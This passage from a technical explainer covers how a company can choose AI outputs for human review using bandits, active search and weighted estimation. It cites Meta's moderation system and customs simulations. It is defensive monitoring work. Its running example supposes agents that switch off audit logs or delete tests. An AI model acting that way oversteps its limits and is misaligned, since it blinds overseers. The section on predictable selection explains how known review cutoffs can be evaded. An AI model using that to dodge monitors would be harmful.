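3. Give each output the index xᵀθ̂ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x). The first term is the estimated error rate and the second is a bonus for unfamiliar features. The constant α sets the size of the bonus.
4. Review the output with the highest index. Add xxᵀ to A, and if the output was an error, add x to b.

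The usual starting value for A, the identity matrix, works poorly when errors are rare. In the same example, one error would raise the estimate to 67% for outputs with an edited test and 33% for all others. Starting A at 50 times the identity matrix reduces these estimates to 3.8% and 1.9%. A linear model can also give estimates below 0% or above 100%, which a logistic model can't.

### Choosing a batch without near-duplicates

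If the company picks the 200 outputs with the highest indices on Monday, it may get 200 near-copies of one session. With LinUCB, it can reduce this repetition by adding xxᵀ to A as soon as it selects each output, because that update doesn't require the label. Each update shrinks the bonus for similar outputs. With α at 1 and A starting as the identity matrix, the bonus is 1.41 for outputs with an edited test and 1.00 for others. Even before any labels come back, selecting ten outputs with an edited test lowers the bonuses to 0.31 and 0.72. In logistic Thompson sampling, the company can shrink Σ in the same way and leave μ unchanged until the labels arrive.

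*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) uses a method that suits neural networks. For each item, it calculates how the model would change if its best guess about the label were correct. The result is a vector whose length reflects the model's uncertainty and whose direction reflects the kind of item. The method then chooses items one at a time with k-means++, which favours items whose vectors are far from those already chosen and so rarely picks two near-duplicates.

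Kim and colleagues also lengthen the vectors of uncertain items and of those likely to bring in more revenue. The method is therefore unlikely to select items that the model confidently scores as fine. Other things being equal, an item scored 0.03 has a vector about a hundredth as long as one scored 0.5. A company whose monitor confidently scores a kind of error as fine would still need to review some outputs at random.

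### When greedy selection may be enough

A greedy policy with features always reviews the outputs that look most likely to be errors. It may still learn about other outputs by accident, because the features of incoming outputs vary. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, show when this variation is enough for a choice between two arms, such as two treatments for a patient. Their main condition, covariate diversity, requires a positive constant λ₀ such that, for every vector u,

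the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] is at least λ₀.

X is a patient's list of features, and the indicator 1{…} keeps only the patients on one side of a dividing line set by u. Under the condition, the features of the patients on each side vary in every direction, wherever the policy draws the line. Each treatment therefore goes to at least a fixed share of patients, however wrong the current estimates are, and those patients vary enough for regression to separate the effects of the features. The estimates converge, and regret grows logarithmically with the number of patients, which is the best possible rate. The proof also assumes that patients arrive independently from a distribution that never changes.

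Greedy selection also has empirical support. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others in which greedy had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that greedy's regret rate, averaged over a prior, almost matches the best that any algorithm could achieve on the same problem when the data are diverse enough.

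Two differences between output review and the treatment problem weaken the case for greedy selection. First, a doctor sees an outcome whichever treatment she chooses, whereas a company learns nothing from an output it skips. Second, a model of rare errors needs a constant feature, always equal to 1, to capture the base rate. If the estimated base rate is low enough, every output falls below the threshold for review, so covariate diversity fails. A fixed budget forces the company to review some outputs anyway, but greedy selection uses all 200 reviews on the top 2%, which may be very similar to each other. Greedy selection may still succeed, because covariate diversity is sufficient for success but not necessary.

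A second simulation by Revelas and colleagues shows one way greedy selection can fail. Each claim had two characteristics, with values between 0 and 1, that raised the probability of fraud equally. A greedy insurer always investigated claims with both characteristics at 1, so it could learn their combined effect but not how much each contributed. Its estimates settled on the wrong values. A randomised rule, which selects claims with probability proportional to their estimated probability of fraud, produced estimates that settled on the right values. The researchers have not proved that it always does so.

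If the company applied the randomised rule to its four streams and already knew their error rates, about 143 of the 200 reviews would go to stream D. The company would find 12.3 errors a week, compared with 16 if it reviewed only D.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows exactly when greedy succeeds. If knowing an inferior policy's true average reward in every situation is always enough to show that the policy is inferior, greedy succeeds from any starting data. Otherwise, some starting data leave it with regret that grows in proportion to time. Suppose the company reviews only code changes and knows that exactly 2% are wrong. Unless its model links code changes to customer answers, the company can't tell from this that 8% of the answers are wrong.

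Greedy-First, a compromise from Bastani and colleagues, starts with greedy selection and tests whether the samples are varied enough for the estimates to converge. If they aren't, it switches to a standard exploring policy.

### New versions, new uses and new errors

A new model version can change error rates on a date the company knows. A new use, such as customers asking an agent to fill in tax forms, usually changes the features. A new kind of error may start without a known date or a change in the features. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, notes that real concept drift, a change in the relationship between features and labels, is very hard to detect without labels.

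One response is to discount old labels. Suppose the company reviews 50 outputs a week in stream B and multiplies the weight of every earlier label by 0.9 each week. The total weight of its labels never exceeds that of 500 new reviews. If B's error rate jumps from 1% to 20%, the estimate moves halfway to the new rate in about seven weeks. Without discounting, a company that had already reviewed B for a year would need another year to get that far. Discounting also reduces the evidence about an unreviewed stream over time, so UCB or Thompson sampling eventually returns to it. The drawbacks are that estimates stay noisier even when nothing changes, and that rare errors stop affecting them, since an error found a year ago has only 0.4% of its original weight.

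A sliding window instead drops labels once they reach a certain age. With a ten-week window, the estimate for B closes half the gap in five weeks and all of it in ten. But in stream A, where one output in 500 is an error, a window of 500 reviews contains no errors 37% of the time. When the only error in the window gets too old, A's estimated error rate drops to zero although A's behaviour hasn't changed.

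For a model update, the company can widen the posterior on the release date. If 500 reviews of stream D have found 40 errors, a uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(41, 461). Dividing both parameters by ten keeps the mean at 8.2% but raises the standard deviation from 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points, so Thompson sampling explores as if stream D had only about 50 reviews. This adds exploration after every release, including harmless ones, and with weekly releases the company would never build up much evidence. Widening on release dates also doesn't help with unannounced changes.

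*FraudFox* (2026) describes a working fraud-detection system for online retail that adapts continuously. It uses an extended Kalman filter, which updates an estimate and its uncertainty with each observation, and it gives older data exponentially less weight. It also keeps a set of precomputed good solutions in case the number of available investigators changes.

The company can also reserve a fixed share of reviews for random outputs, as epsilon-greedy does. If it otherwise reviews only stream D, making 20 of the 200 weekly reviews random means finding about one fewer error a week. If B's error rate then rose to 20%, the random reviews would find an error in B about once a week. After a year of stable error rates, KL-UCB would take about ten weeks to find the first error in B following the same rise. Random reviews are much less useful for finding a new error that affects one output in 1,000,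 because 20 reviews a week would find one only about every 50 weeks.

A larger exploration share doesn't always lead to earlier detection of a change. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) includes simulations of sudden changes that affect only 1% of the input space. On one two-dimensional test problem, a change twice the size of the noise took an average of 41 steps to detect with an exploration rate of 0.2 and 64 with a rate of 0.8. Random samples rarely land in so small an area, so it probably helps to follow up where something already looks unusual.

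### Meta's content moderation system

Meta has used a contextual bandit to choose social media posts for human review. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 15,000 reviewers were checking over two million items a day by December 2021. Meta had many risk models, each designed to detect a kind of violation such as hate speech or nudity. Meta learned how severe a post was only if someone reviewed it, and the models' reliability kept changing as people found new ways to avoid detection.

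Scores from different models aren't comparable, so the bandit learns how to rescale each one:

1. It divides each model's scores into ranges and uses regression to estimate how much severity a given score in that range represents.
2. It adds a UCB bonus, which is larger for ranges with few recent labels.
3. It gives each post the highest rescaled score from any model.
4. It updates the estimates every five minutes, gives labels less weight with every hour of age, and drops them after a fixed period.

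A post's place in the queue also depends on how fast it is spreading. The bonus helps Meta try out new risk models quickly. After the 2021 European football final, people used certain emojis to abuse Black players, and Meta added a handwritten rule for posts that combined those emojis with football. The bandit could learn from reviews how reliable the rule was, and reduce its influence when the trend passed.

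Meta tested the system from 9 to 20 August 2021 against its previous method, a single model for all kinds of violation. The main metric was "integrity value". To calculate it, Meta multiplied each reviewed post's severity by its predicted future views plus a constant, then added up the results. Reviewers handled 963,908 items chosen by the bandit and 1,184,526 chosen by the old method. For the same reviewing capacity, the bandit achieved 13% more integrity value (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%).

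The company ran the test on its own system with its own metric, which depends on its predictions of future views. The true gain could be close to zero or about twice the reported figure. Since the old method used one model and the new one combined many, the test can't show how much of the gain came from exploration. Integrity value also leaves out harmful posts that nobody reviewed.

Avadhanula and colleagues also say, without showing the calculation, that the old method would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the result. That is about 52 hours for each of 15,000 reviewers, or roughly 3% of a full-time job, which seems low for a 13% gain.

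*Bandits for Online Calibration* was a 2022 workshop paper at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Meta's later public account, *How Meta prioritizes content for review*, updated in November 2024, lists severity, speed of sharing and likelihood of violation as the main factors. It doesn't mention a bandit, so it is unclear whether Meta still uses one.

### Customs inspection

Customs offices usually inspect only a small share of imports and learn about fraud mainly from those inspections. Kim and colleagues had records from three African countries that had inspected nearly everything, so they knew which declarations were fraudulent. They could therefore replay several years of trade and reveal a declaration's label only when an inspection policy selected it.

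The simulated office started with a month of labelled data, reduced its inspections to 10% of imports and retrained its model every week. One policy inspected only the items the model rated most suspicious. Another chose 90% of its inspections that way and 10% at random. The table shows the extra tax collected under each policy as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections, averaged over the last 13 weeks.

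| Country | Fraud rate | No exploration | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, the main source of one type of goods had shifted to a different country, and the greedy policy kept inspecting a narrow group of importers. Over the whole period, it inspected 1,392 importers, and about 12% of its inspections found fraud. A policy with 10% exploration, which used a more elaborate method than random choice, found fraud in about 28% of its inspections. Most of the gain came later, when the retrained model targeted importers first found through exploration. One importer had made 59 declarations, eight of them fraudulent, before an exploratory inspection caught him. The model then detected larger frauds by the same importer.

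The choice of exploration method mattered little. In country T, random exploration reached 56.7%, while the best of the three more sophisticated methods reached 57.7%. Using every inspection to explore did worse than the mixed policies in all three countries.

Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, added a fourth country, C, and let the exploration share change each week. Their method, ADAPT, scores from 0 to 1 how much new declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks. A bandit then chooses an exploration share within 0.25 of that score, favouring shares that have recently led to good precision. The next table shows precision in the last six months, as a percentage of the highest possible.

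| Country | No exploration | ADAPT | Best fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 26.4% | 29.8% | 29.9% (20% exploration) |
| T | 9.6% | 39.1% | 44.7% (10% exploration) |
| M | 96.4% | 87.0% | 96.4% (no exploration) |
| N | 87.4% | 85.7% | 87.4% (no exploration) |

By then, greedy targeting in country T was no better than random inspection, which scored 10.0%. Exploration lowered performance by nine percentage points in country M and two in N, where the old fraud patterns still held. ADAPT's advantage is that it avoids the worst result without relying on the best fixed shares, which are known only in hindsight.

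ADAPT's drift score measures changes in the declarations, so it is only a rough guide to how much exploration is worthwhile. The scores for countries C and N both ended near 0.2, but the best exploration share was 20% in C and zero in N. ADAPT did help with unfamiliar cases: among new importers in country T, it secured 13.2% of the possible revenue, compared with 1.1% for greedy selection.

Country T's drift was severe, and in the other three countries exploration made a modest difference or did harm. An AI company can't tell in advance which country it resembles, so a small exploration share serves as insurance against severe drift. The company would have to wait longer for any benefit than the simulated customs offices, which inspected roughly 700 to 1,600 items in a typical week in the three larger countries. The importers in these replays also couldn't respond to the policy by changing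 their behaviour.

### Predictable selection

People who know how a company selects outputs for review can avoid it. If the company reviews only sessions longer than 30 minutes, a contractor who wants to hide poor work can split the work into 25-minute sessions. Engineers can also hide errors from review unintentionally. If they adjust an agent's instructions until the alerts stop, they may have removed the errors or only moved them below the monitor's cutoff. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) uses "adversarial drift" for changes that fraudsters make in response to detection and "natural drift" for changes in the behaviour of genuine users.

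Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other, the inspector, decides whether to inspect. If the inspector always inspects, nobody breaks the rule and the inspections are wasted, but if the inspector never does, people break it freely. In the standard game, neither side can settle on a predictable choice, so the inspector has to randomise.

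Suppose someone who breaks the rule gains g if nobody notices and pays a penalty F if an inspector catches them. If the chance of inspection is q, breaking the rule pays on average when (1 − q)g > qF, so the inspector can deter it by setting q to at least g/(g + F). With a gain of £100 and a penalty of £900, that means inspecting 10% of cases. Under a fixed cutoff, q is zero for every case below the cutoff, so no penalty is large enough to deter anyone who can stay below it.

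Giving every output a minimum selection probability removes these safe places. It also lets a model eventually get labels for outputs it wrongly classifies as fine, and provides the overlap that analysts need to estimate error rates. The company can publish such a rule without showing people how to avoid review, as long as they can't predict the random draws.

Kim and colleagues use randomness partly because importers might work out how the model selects items. In one version of their method, if the model's recent results fall below a set level, the office treats this as a possible attack and chooses its exploratory inspections at random. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) sets minimum and maximum probabilities for each selection strategy, so the system can switch quickly when another strategy starts to work better.

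A small minimum chance of review is a weak deterrent. With 20 random reviews among 10,000 outputs, each output has at least a 0.2% chance of review, so the penalty would have to be about 500 times the gain to deter a violation. Someone could break the rule about 350 times before the chance of being caught by a random review reached 50%. To raise the minimum to 2%, the company would have to assign all 200 of its reviews at random.

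## When errors are rare

In the running example 2.8% of outputs are errors, so even random review finds five or six a week. Serious errors can be far rarer. Suppose an agent switches off an audit log in one output in 10,000, or about once a week. Random review needs 10,000 reviews on average to find the first case, which takes 50 weeks at 200 a week. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 reviews find no cases. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company would need about 30,000 reviews, which would take almost three years.

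A monitor can greatly shorten the search even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose it flags 90% of these errors and 1% of all other outputs. In an average week it flags 0.9 errors and 100 other outputs, a precision of 0.9%. Reviewing every flagged output takes only half the budget and finds an average of nine errors in ten weeks, whereas using the whole budget on randomly chosen outputs finds an average of one in 50 weeks.

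False alarms grow with traffic. At 50 million outputs a week, the same monitor would raise 500,000 of them. For half of all flags to be real errors, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.009% without missing any more errors.

### What a clean record rules out

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random reviews find no errors is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n error-free reviews rule out error rates above roughly 3/n at the 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well when n is above about 30.

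A week of 200 reviews with no errors found therefore rules out only error rates above 1.5%. A full year of such weeks rules out rates above 0.03%, which is still three times the rate at which agents switch off the log. Finding a single error among the n reviews raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only half, the limit when they find none doubles to about 6/n.

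### Bandits with almost nothing to learn from

Suppose the company has done 10,000 reviews, including 100 in one stream that found no errors. UCB1's bonus for that stream is √(2 ln 10,000 / 100), or 0.43. KL-UCB uses a tighter bound for yes-or-no labels, and its index is 0.088. If the stream's true error rate is one in 10,000, UCB1's figure is about 4,300 times the true rate and KL-UCB's is about 880 times.

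Such large bounds make a policy explore almost evenly. The table repeats the rough one-year calculation for the four streams with every error rate a hundred times lower than before, so stream D's rate is 0.08%.

| Policy | Share of reviews in stream D | Errors found in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 25% | 2.9 |
| UCB1 | 25% | 2.9 |
| KL-UCB | 36% | 3.7 |
| Stream D only | 100% | 8.3 |

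At the original error rates, KL-UCB came within 4% of the number of errors found by reviewing only D. At these lower rates, it finds less than half as many as reviewing only D. Real results would also vary a lot from these averages, since a year of evenly split reviews finds two errors in D on average, and none about one time in eight.

Thompson sampling has a related problem if it starts from the flat Beta(1, 1) prior, whose mean is 50%. After 100 reviews with no errors, a stream's estimated error rate is still 1 in 102, or about 1%. Suppose reviewers have found two errors in 2,000 reviews of D, for an estimate of 0.15%. Thompson sampling would choose the first stream over D 86% of the time, mostly because of the prior.

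A better prior starts from a plausible error rate m, taken from past incidents or similar streams. Greece's border system did this when it pooled results across types of traveller. The prior Beta(1, 1/m − 1) has a mean of m. With m at 0.028%, the average of the four lowered rates, the prior is about Beta(1, 3570). With this prior, the barely reviewed stream wins 22% of the draws in the same situation.

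This prior carries the weight of about 3,570 imaginary reviews, so new reviews move its estimate slowly. If a stream has a true error rate of 2% and 200 reviews find four errors, the estimate rises only to 0.13%. That puts the stream at the top of the ranking, but it is far too low as an estimate of the error rate itself. Beta(0.1, 357) has almost the same mean and a tenth of the weight, and the same four errors would raise its estimate to 0.74%. However, half of its initial draws are below two in a million, so a new stream would rarely get a review.

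### Sorting by score before choosing

A policy can use much larger differences in error rate if it divides outputs into bands by monitor score and treats each band as a stream. In the audit-log example, 0.9% of flagged outputs are errors, compared with one in 99,000 of the rest, a ratio of nearly 900. Among the company's four original streams, the highest error rate was only 40 times the lowest.

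The company could review all 101 flagged outputs each week and draw the remaining 99 reviews at random from the unflagged ones. Those 99 would find an error about once in 19 years. Even a year without finding one would rule out only error rates above 0.06% among unflagged outputs, so the company could still be missing almost six errors a week.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested a ranking of this kind on language models. They gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and collected five answers to each prompt. An automatic judge marked each answer as safe or unsafe. They then trained a classifier on those results, using the wording and meaning of the prompts, and used it to rank the prompts that had produced no unsafe answer. A separate run of 150 answers per prompt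 showed which of these could fail. Five safe answers are very weak evidence that a prompt won't fail, since they rule out only failure rates above 45%.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers judged unsafe | 7.5% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in five answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the longer run | 790 | 214 |
| Share of those failures in the top-ranked tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

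The ranking found 2.5 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth would for Qwen, and 1.9 times as many for Gemma. The gain was smaller for Gemma, whose failures were rarer and whose classifier had only 84 failing prompts to learn from, compared with 771 for Qwen. The budget was for model runs rather than human reviews. Some of the hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes, because the judge agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers and one unsafe verdict in 150 was enough to count as a hidden failure.

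### Looking near errors already found

Much of that gain did not require a trained classifier. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed, and found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice for Qwen and 1.7 times as many for Gemma. After finding its first disabled audit log, a company could similarly review the sessions most like the one in which the log was disabled.

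Scoring only the neighbours of labelled items also saves computing time. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) reports results similar to a full search with as little as a thousandth of the computation. The method worked better for categories whose images cluster together, such as "monster truck", than for scattered ones, such as "electric blue". Cases where an agent repeats the same faulty command in many sessions resemble the clustered categories, while cases of misleading a customer are probably more scattered.

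### Active search

Active search is the problem of finding as many members of a rare class as possible with a fixed number of labels. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (2012) derives the optimal policy from Bayesian decision theory. This policy picks the item with the highest sum of its own probability of belonging to the class and the expected number of later finds once its label is known. Computing this exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of labels left, so practical policies look only one label ahead (greedy selection) or two.

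Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, found a cheaper way to take the whole budget into account. Their policy, ENS, pretends that after the next label it must choose all the remaining items at once. If r reviews remain after this one, the score of item x is

P(x) + E[sum of the r highest probabilities once x's label is known].

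The expectation averages over the two possible labels of x. Suppose the company has 11 reviews left. Many unrelated outputs each have a 5% chance of being an error. Another output has only a 2% chance, but it comes from one of 40 sessions that followed the same odd instruction. If it is an error, the chance of an error in each of the other 39 sessions rises to 60%.

- Reviewing an unrelated output scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.55.
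- Reviewing the session scores 0.02 + 0.02 × (10 × 0.60) + 0.98 × (10 × 0.05) = 0.63.

ENS therefore reviews the session, although its outputs are less likely to be errors. With three or fewer reviews left, it would switch to the unrelated outputs, because too few reviews would remain to make use of the results. A policy that looks only two labels ahead would never choose the session.

Jiang and colleagues tested the policies on 120 drug-screening problems, each with over 100,000 compounds, less than 1.5% of them active. Each search started from one known active compound and could label up to 500 compounds. The table gives the average number of active compounds found for two standard ways of describing a molecule.

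| Policy | ECFP4 description | GpiDAPH3 description |
|---|---|---|
| Label about 5,000 at random, then test the 500 likeliest | 189 | 134 |
| Greedy | 289 | 255 |
| Two labels ahead | 297 | 261 |
| ENS | 303 | 276 |

Most of the benefit comes from letting each label guide the next choice, which greedy selection already does. ENS adds another 5% to 8%. It finds fewer targets than the two-step policy for about the first 200 labels, so a manager who checked progress early might well cancel it.

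Selection finds fewer positives when items are chosen in larger batches. On ten of the problems, greedy selection found 270 active compounds when choosing one at a time but 208 when choosing in batches of 100. The batch version of ENS found 301 in batches of five but 264 in batches of 100. Choosing 40 reviews each morning could therefore be an easy improvement for a company that now picks all 200 on Monday. Jiang and colleagues also found that it helps to assume, while filling a batch, that every item already chosen will turn out negative. This lowers the estimates for similar items, which makes the batch more varied.

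An AI company shouldn't expect to find 300 errors in 500 reviews. It helped the molecule searches that similar molecules tend to behave alike and that every search began with a known target. ENS also depends on the probability model, and Jiang and colleagues warn that looking ahead could do harm if the model is wrong. For example, a made-up probability of 60% for the 39 other sessions would send reviewers to look for errors that aren't there.

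Counting every find equally can also fill the week's reviews with copies of one fault, a weakness that the airline-agent experiment shared. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) gives a find more credit if reviewers have seen few of its kind. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett, 2021) combines unreliable labels that are easy to get with accurate ones that take more effort, much as a company might use an AI reviewer before a human. For very large collections, *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) trains a small neural network to imitate ENS, which makes decisions much faster with only a minor loss in finds.

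### Training a monitor when almost everything is fine

When one output in 10,000 is an error, ordinary training tends to produce a classifier that labels every output "no error", because the data contain little else. Silcock and Löwe (2026) note in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that if 1% of documents belong to the rare class, labelling 1,000 at random yields only about ten examples of it. If one output in 10,000 is an error, a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain no errors.

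The usual way to save labels is uncertainty sampling, which sends people the items with scores closest to 0.5. *FailureSpot* (2026) does this for robots, choosing whole recordings for people to annotate based on a failure detector's uncertainty about them. The method can fail badly when one class is rare. Suppose a monitor ranks every error above every fine output, but the score that separates the two is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The 200 outputs closest to 0.5 may then all be fine. Zhang, Katz-Samuels and Nowak (2022) prove in *GALAXY* that in the worst case uncertainty sampling selects no rare examples.

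Their method, GALAXY, searches for the dividing line. With two classes, it works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the labels so far and sort all items by score.
2. Find the closest pair of labelled items in this order that have different labels, and label the item midway between them.
3. Repeat until two neighbours have different labels. With 10,000 items, this takes about 14 labels if the classes are perfectly separated.
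4. Look for other such boundaries. When there are none left to find, label items on either side of the known ones, then retrain.

If the ranking is good, about half the items near the line belong to the rare class. Zhang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each class. With two classes, labelling every item as fine scores only 50%. On house-number images, 7% of which belonged to the rare class, GALAXY reached 92% with 1,700 labels, while the next best method needed 2,500 to reach the same score.

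GALAXY needs each label before it can choose the next item, so several reviewers can't work at once. It also selects items around false boundaries created by wrong labels. *Improved Algorithm for Deep Active Learning under Imbalance via Optimal Separation* (Nuggehalli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with a method called DIRECT, which estimates the single cutoff that would misclassify the fewest items. Half of each round's labels go to random items in the range where that cutoff might lie, which narrows as labels come in. The other half go to the items closest to the estimated cutoff. When the researchers made 20% of labels wrong on one image dataset, earlier methods did worse than choosing items at random, while DIRECT needed over 60% fewer labels than random choice. With no wrong labels on the same data, GALAXY was slightly better than DIRECT.

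Both teams also tried always labelling the items most likely to be in the rare class. This collected more rare examples than GALAXY or DIRECT but trained a worse classifier, because many of the examples were ones it already recognised.

A bandit can choose among selection methods when it isn't clear which one suits the data. *Algorithm Selection for Deep Active Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes TAILOR, a system that treats each method as an arm and chooses by Thompson sampling. It rewards a method more for finding examples of classes with few labels so far, and multiplies the weight of old results by 0.9 each round. TAILOR was about as accurate as the best single method, or better, on nine of ten image datasets. When rewarded for finding positives, it found the most on three of four datasets. It starts from a flat prior, chosen to suit any dataset,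 though its designers say users could set a more specific one. A flat prior does little harm when each round has at least 500 labels, as in their tests. At 200 reviews a week, even their smallest experiment, ten rounds of 500, would take the company 25 weeks.

The image results are encouraging, but the rare classes in GALAXY's tests each had at least 500 examples to find. The company's agents disable one audit log a week, so filling half of a 200-review batch with these errors would require almost two years of stored transcripts and a monitor good enough to find them all.

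Reweighting makes better use of the errors a company has already found. GALAXY's training procedure weights each example in inverse proportion to the number of labels in its class. With four errors and 196 fine outputs, each error counts 49 times as much as a fine output, so the classifier can't do well by ignoring errors. But it still has only four errors to learn from, and its scores are no longer probabilities. Weighting errors by w multiplies the odds by w, so a true probability of 1% becomes a score of about 33% when w is 49. The company should convert each score p′ back to a probability, p′/(p′ + w(1 − p′)), before comparing the value of different reviews.

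Labels can also come from a language model. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared such labels with actively chosen human labels for detecting hate speech on TikTok. With three of the four text models tested, a classifier trained on 25,000 labels from a GPT model ($29) beat one trained on 530 human labels ($44). With the fourth, the two were comparable. In AI review, however, a model that labels outputs may miss the same errors as the model that produced the outputs.

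These methods train a classifier to recognise errors. Using reviewers' corrections to train the AI system itself is a different problem. *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues, 2026) examined why active selection fails to beat random selection on language generation with 100 to 500 examples. In translation, neither the informativeness nor the diversity of the chosen examples predicted how well the trained model performed.

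### Planted errors

If reviewers can't find enough errors, engineers could create some deliberately, for example by inserting 50 backdoors into code changes and using them as training examples with known labels. If one output in 10,000 has an error, finding 50 real errors by random review would take about 500,000 reviews, or about 48 years.

The monitor may learn the planted kinds of error and miss the rest. No experiment on planted errors in AI outputs appears to have measured this directly, but Silcock and Löwe tested a close equivalent. They looked for hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. The classifier started with 50 examples of hate speech, all directed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. Each selection method then chose 1,000 more comments for labelling over ten rounds. The table shows the share of hate speech that the final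 classifier caught, averaged over 25 runs.

| Selection method | Against Muslims | Against other religious groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 17% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 10% | 2% |
| BADGE | 22% | 10% |
| Discriminative active learning | 53% | 55% |

Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection because the classifier confidently scored the kinds of hateful comments missing from the starting examples as harmless, so the method rarely selected them. BADGE had the same weakness. It chooses varied items but favours uncertain ones, much like the method in the customs simulations. Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones and picks those that look least like anything labelled so far. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected on average, 94 were directed at groups missing from the starting examples.

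That success came with many false alarms, as fewer than 20% of the comments that any of the classifiers flagged were in the target class. A biased start also did not always matter. When Silcock and Löwe repeated the test on news articles, all eight active methods caught 86% to 91% of the missing topic, compared with 56% for random selection. They suggest that the difference depends on how easily the classifier separates the target class from everything else. Subtle misconduct by an agent is likely to be harder to separate.

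A company can check for the same bias by planting several kinds of error and keeping one kind out of training. If a monitor trained on backdoors and deleted tests also catches falsified logs, it has probably learned something general. Having different people write the planted errors helps, since a monitor might otherwise learn to recognise one engineer's style. The company also has to leave planted errors out when it calculates error rates. Fifty of them among 10,000 outputs would raise an apparent rate of 0.01% to 0.51%.

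### Errors that no allocation can find

Every method here needs some evidence of where the errors are, whether a score, a similar past error or a label. Jiang and colleagues prove that no search policy that runs in practical time can guarantee finding any fixed fraction of the targets the best policy would find. Their proof uses a case where a small hidden set of items reveals the location of many targets, but a search has almost no chance of finding that set.

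Only random review can find an error that the monitor scores as harmless and that resembles nothing reviewers have seen. If the company reserves 20 reviews a week for random review, an error affecting one output in 10,000 will go undetected for almost ten years on average and occur about 500 times in that period. Using all 200 weekly reviews this way would shorten the wait to 50 weeks, but the company would then find only about a third as many ordinary errors as it could by reviewing stream D. The company would do better to deny agents permission to switch off the audit log.

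## Estimating the overall error rate from unevenly chosen reviews

A company that aims its reviews at likely errors will find a higher error rate among reviewed outputs than among all outputs. Suppose the company in the running example does 160 of its 200 weekly reviews in stream D and spreads the other 40 evenly over A, B and C. On average it finds 12.8 errors in D and 0.4 elsewhere, so 6.6% of the reviewed outputs are errors. The true rate across all 10,000 outputs is 2.8%.

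Trends in the raw figure are no more reliable. If the company went back to an even split, the error rate among reviewed outputs would fall from 6.6% to 2.8% with no change in the AI system.

### Dividing by the selection probability

The company can correct for uneven selection with inverse-probability weighting, in which each reviewed output stands for others like it. As before, Y is 1 for an error and Z is 1 for a reviewed output. If πᵢ is the selection probability of output i, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the total number of errors is

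T̂ = Σ ZᵢYᵢ / πᵢ.

Zᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ, so the average value of each term is πᵢ × Yᵢ/πᵢ = Yᵢ. The terms therefore add up, on average, to the true number of errors. This holds however good or bad the monitor is, as long as the company knows every πᵢ and none is zero, because weighting can't account for outputs that had no chance of selection.

In stream D, the selection probability is 160/2,500, or 6.4%, so each error counts as 15.625. In the other streams it is 40/7,500, or 0.53%, so each error counts as 187.5. In an average week the estimate is

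12.8 × 15.625 + 0.427 × 187.5 = 200 + 80 = 280.

The weekly estimate comes within 20 of the true 280 in fewer than one week in ten. In about 65% of weeks, the 40 reviews outside D find no errors, and the estimate averages only 200. Each error they find adds 187.5.

The estimate's standard deviation is about 132 errors, or 1.3 percentage points. Drawing all 200 reviews at random from the 10,000 outputs would give 1.2 points, so the uneven selection loses little precision and finds 13 errors a week instead of 5.6. But making the selection much more uneven would make the estimate much less precise, because about 85% of the variance comes from the 40 reviews outside D. If the company cut those to ten, each error found there would count as 750, and the standard deviation would nearly double, to about 250 errors.

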